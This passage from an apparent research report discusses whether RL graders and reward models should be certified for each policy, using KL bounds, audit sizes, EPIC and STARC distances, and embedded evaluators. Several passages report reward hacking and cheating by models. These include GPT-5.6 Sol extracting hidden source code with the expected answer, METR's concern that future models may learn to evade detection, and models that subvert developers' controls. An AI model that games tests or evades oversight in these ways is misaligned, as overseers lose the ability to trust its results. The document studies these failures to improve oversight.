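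KL divergence gives another limit. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats (units based on natural logarithms). At 0.02 nats this is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. At 10 nats it is more than 2, which says nothing, since no probability can change by more than 1. A sharper limit comes from finding the highest new rate q that satisfies

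$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le \mathrm{KL}$$

where p is the old rate. The table applies both limits to a starting rate of 1%.

| KL divergence from the audited policy | Highest possible rate, Pinsker | Highest possible rate, sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 22% |
| 2 | no limit | 58% |
| 10 | no limit | no limit |

Developers could reuse the old labels by giving more weight to outputs that have become more likely, as Ackermann and colleagues do when they retrain reward models, but uneven weights make the set of labels less informative. A formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that after best-of-16, 299 reweighted labels can provide as little information as 36 new ones. After a long training run, they could provide almost none.

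These limits describe the worst case, and real error rates may change far less, as they did in Zhang's experiments. But a grader can still become less accurate as the policy gets stronger. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on answers to competition maths problems from models that were right 17% to 26% of the time. All nine were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, on answers from models that were right 42% to 50% of the time.

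### When to renew a certificate

A *per-policy certificate* would document that a grader meets stated error limits on one policy's outputs. It would have to list the versions of the policy and the grader, the prompts, the sampling settings and the source of the reference labels. A successful test on 299 outputs could establish with 95% confidence that accepted errors make up less than 1% of outputs under those conditions, and less than 15% after best-of-16. The certificate could not guarantee that training would improve the policy.

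A developer would need a new audit after changing the grader, its instructions, the prompts or the sampling settings. Training is harder to deal with because it changes the policy at every step. If an audit finds accepted errors in 1% of outputs and the developer can tolerate 5%, the sharper KL limit guarantees a tolerable rate only until the policy has moved about 0.04 nats from the audited version. A long run can move the policy much further, so a single audit can't cover the whole run.

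The practical alternative is to repeat the audit at planned checkpoints, and sooner if the reward jumps or the outputs suddenly change in length or format. For an overall confidence of 95%, ten audits need 528 labels each, or 5,280 in total, if none finds an accepted error. Most developers can afford this at a dollar or more per label, but if each label takes an hour of expert time, the labeling would take one person about two and a half years. The guarantee still covers only the audited checkpoints and the small policy changes that the limits allow.

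## Whether graders should be certified model by model

The case for per-policy certificates depends on four premises: that graders' error rates vary with the policy, that the variation is large enough to change training results, that developers can measure it beforehand, and that acting on the measurement is worthwhile. The evidence is strong for the first premise and gets weaker with each one after it.

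### How well the premises hold up

Most graders, with the main exception of Lean's kernel, make more mistakes on some policies than on others. For example, language models that check maths solutions miss more of a stronger model's errors than of a weaker model's, and human raters accepted more of a reading-comprehension model's wrong answers after the model was trained than before.

The effect isn't specific to language models. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied two reward functions for a simulated maze, each learned alongside a policy. The two policies had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. When the team trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns were −27.3 and −30.7. Apparently, each reward was reasonable along the routes its own policy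 took but misleading elsewhere.

It is less clear how much the variation matters for training. The best evidence comes from InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which improved one small policy more than any of 12 other reward models did but badly damaged two other policies. In other experiments the differences were modest, and some errors did no visible harm. Most of the policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Serious mismatches exist, but it is unknown how often the developer of a leading model would run into one.

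Developers can measure a grader's error rates on a policy's current outputs if they have good reference labels and enough wrong outputs, but they can't yet use those rates to predict how training will go. Reward models that are good at picking a policy's best answers can still train it poorly, and some weaknesses appear only late in a run. A certificate could therefore cover a grader's error rates but not how well it will train the policy, which is what developers most want to know.

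Whether an audit is worth its cost depends on the stakes. It pays for itself if

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

where p is the chance that the grader is unsuitable for the policy, q the chance that the audit reveals this in time, L the loss from a failed run and c the cost of the audit. Suppose p is 5% and q is 50%. Ten audits with 5,280 labels at a dollar each are worthwhile if a failed run would cost more than about $211,000. At $50 per label, the threshold is about $10.6 million. These values of p and q are invented, and the published experiments cover too few graders to estimate them. The formula also leaves out the cost of rejecting a grader that would have worked. Still, it suggests that small audits with cheap labels are easy to justify, while audits by experts make sense only for expensive or dangerous failures.

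### Objections to certificates

A policy changes with every update, so a grader's certificate soon applies to an outdated version of the model. The worst-case limits on error rates hold only for small changes to the policy, so a single certificate can't cover a whole training run. Developers could renew the certificate based on how far the policy has moved, rather than after a set number of steps.

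Choosing a grader for its record on one policy may also favour a grader that works well only on that policy. The maze rewards suited only the policies that developed alongside them, and even a single model's policy changes during training. Developers can reduce this risk by also testing graders on outputs that the current policy rarely writes, including best-of-n selections, planted errors and answers from stronger models. They should report those results separately, because mixing them in would distort the estimate of the current error rate.

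More troublingly, a certificate might make developers trust a grader they would otherwise have watched. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that one of its tests was unreliable for a particular model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. METR used these tasks for evaluation, not training, but if an automatic test had rewarded Sol during training, it could have reinforced the cheating.

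OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related experience with a model trained for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access.

Developers could also try many graders until one earns a certificate by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 graders, each with a true accepted-error rate of exactly 1%, and certifies any that makes no such error on 299 outputs. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The remedy is to test the chosen grader again on fresh outputs, preferably drawn by someone else. If people read the certificates, narrow wording and an expiry condition would help with the broader problem of misplaced trust.

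Public benchmarks screen out very poor reward models within minutes, which is a good reason to run one first. Critics could also argue that this screening is enough, but developers rarely have to choose between a good reward model and a terrible one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that the negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results emerged among top models as reward models improved. Malik and colleagues describe benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for strong training.

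### Comparing rewards without a policy

If researchers could measure directly how close a grader is to the ground truth reward, they might not need to test it on each policy. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions for this purpose, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores differences that can't change which policy is best. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the distance. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives an agent a bonus for reaching a promising position and takes it back when the agent leaves.

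The calculation first removes any potential shaping. For a grader that scores whole answers, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. It then finds the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of situations, known as the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

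A small distance limits *regret*, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward instead of the policy that is best for the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards and γ is the discount on later rewards (0 if there is only one step). K is the largest factor by which either of the two policies visits a situation more often than the coverage distribution does.

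The bound is almost useless for language models because K is so large. Small increases in each token's probability can make a 200-token output about 17,000 times as likely after training. If the coverage distribution is the starting policy's outputs, K is then at least 17,000. For rewards of size 1, the bound could rule out a loss of 1 only if the distance were below about 0.000004.

The coverage distribution also makes the comparison depend on the policy again. In the example of models W and S, suppose all prompts are equally hard and the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the true reward is 0.88 on W's answers and 0.39 on S's, so the EPIC distance is 0.24 for W and 0.55 for S.

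Gleave and colleagues show that the measured distance between two rewards can be badly misleading when coverage is poorly chosen. They designed a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except for a larger prize at a false target. Measured on situations from random movement, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, while a reward learned by regression was further away, at 0.036. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the regression reward. Random movement rarely reached the false target, and expert play was even less likely to reach it. When the team combined both kinds of behaviour, the sample included the false target, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

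Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a stronger guarantee. EPIC's bound scales with the size of the raw rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same. STARC metrics remove more of the irrelevant differences and then standardise the scale. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

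where J is a policy's expected true reward, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. This covers any pair of policies, not just the best ones. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so whenever the distance is large, there is some pair of policies for which relying on the learned reward would be costly.

In random environments with 32 states and four actions, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, versus 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates from samples were less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the real distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

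A small STARC distance would be close to an ideal certificate, because its guarantee would hold for every policy. A large distance is harder to interpret, because the pair of policies that the grader badly misranks may never arise in a particular training run. A grader could therefore fail this test and still suit the model a developer wants to train. Neither STARC nor EPIC distance measures learning speed. Graders A and B, which rank four answers in the same order but with very different spreads of scores, have an EPIC distance of 0, even though a policy could learn far more slowly from B.

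The larger obstacle is that both methods need the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, reasoning that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be correct. Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence, however, because they often make the same mistakes. A carefully built proxy can help, but someone must first establish its distance from the true reward. If the proxy is within 0.1 of the true reward and a grader is within 0.1 of the proxy, the grader is within 0.2 of the true reward.

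Ordinary test error is easier to measure, but Skalse and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing once training has changed the policy's outputs. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of a policy's outputs. The other 0.1% are worthless, but it scores them 2, while a correct answer scores 1. Its average error is only 0.002, yet a policy that learned to write only the worthless outputs would earn no true reward. That would take a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original policy, but 0.37 nats is enough to raise the share of worthless outputs to 10%.

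### Robust graders and certified recipes

Another approach is to build graders that work for any policy, which would undermine the first premise. Lean's kernel comes closest, but only for formal proofs. For other work, developers can remove particular weaknesses, such as by having a judge commit to its own answer first or training a verifier on errors designed to be convincing.

It is hard to prove that a grader is robust to policies nobody has trained yet. To show with 95% confidence that a grader suits at least 90% of some group of policies, a tester would need to try it on 29 policies drawn at random from the group and find no failures. That could require 29 training runs, and the result would be weak evidence about policies outside the group. Claims of robustness are therefore most convincing when they follow from how the grader works, as they do for a proof checker.

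Malik and colleagues suggest reusing the recipe behind a successful reward model rather than its finished parameters. A recipe includes the preference data, the training settings and the choice of starting model. Testers could certify a recipe by building reward models from it for several policies and checking the results. Parts of a recipe seem to carry over, since combining two sets of preference data improved the average benchmark score for every starting model the team tried.

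Other parts depend heavily on the starting model. On the mathematics portion of RewardBench 2, reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B beat 70-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama and Tulu. If a recipe tells developers to start from their own model, the reward model inherits that model's strengths and gaps. A certified recipe would raise the odds of a good grader, but developers would still have to test the one they built.

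### Which approach fits which use

A laboratory training its own model is best placed to use per-policy audits, because it has the policy, can sample as many outputs as it likes and can repeat the audit at checkpoints. It can first narrow the candidate graders using a proven recipe and a public benchmark, then use its labels to audit the few that remain.

The publisher of a reward model can't audit every policy others train with it. But the publisher could report training results for several policies from different families, including any failures, along with error rates for each known type of mistake. A single overall score would have hidden the harm that InternLM2-1.8B-Reward did to some policies. Publishing the recipe and training data would let users build a version for their own model, though each user would still need a small audit.

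Safety training is the hardest case because a rare error can matter more than the grader's average accuracy. The worst-case reasoning behind STARC fits here, but the true reward is especially hard to write down when the aim is to discourage deception. Developers could use mechanical checks wherever possible and, instead of relying on random samples, search for outputs that a grader wrongly accepts.

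When a grader finds almost nothing wrong with a policy's outputs, the policy may have improved, or its errors may have become harder to see. METR raised a similar concern about cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

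### What developers and evaluators do now

Some research teams, including the developers of QED-Nano, already test graders on their own policy's outputs. Outside assessments of the leading companies have focused on models rather than graders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, meant to support claims about those models' capabilities and safeguards.

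In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to admitting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model come too late for risks that arise during development. Embedded evaluators could in principle examine graders too, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) expects them to "watch models take shape in training". However, none of the assignments announced so far is about graders.

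Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, covers testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, so the price of labels need not prevent grader audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR in October. The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

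In November, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, who will examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). This resembles a grader audit, but it concerns tests of trained models, not the scores used to train them.

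Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to checking a grader against the model it trains. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work there for four months, and one of their four topics is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Studying that may involve examining rewards, but none of the topics is a grader's error rate on the outputs of the model it trains. Companies may measure this internally without publishing the results.

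Grader audits would fit the framework in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the first claim that developers must be able to make is that training did not incentivise subversion. An evaluator could collect outputs in which the policy tried to evade a control and look up the scores they received in training. If the grader scored them above the policy's average for the same prompts, training was making such outputs more likely.

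The public might not see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could publish its conclusions and disclose the redactions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. METR warned readers not to treat its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

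Outside evaluators can disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A grader certificate would benefit from a similar second opinion, especially on which outputs count as errors. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.
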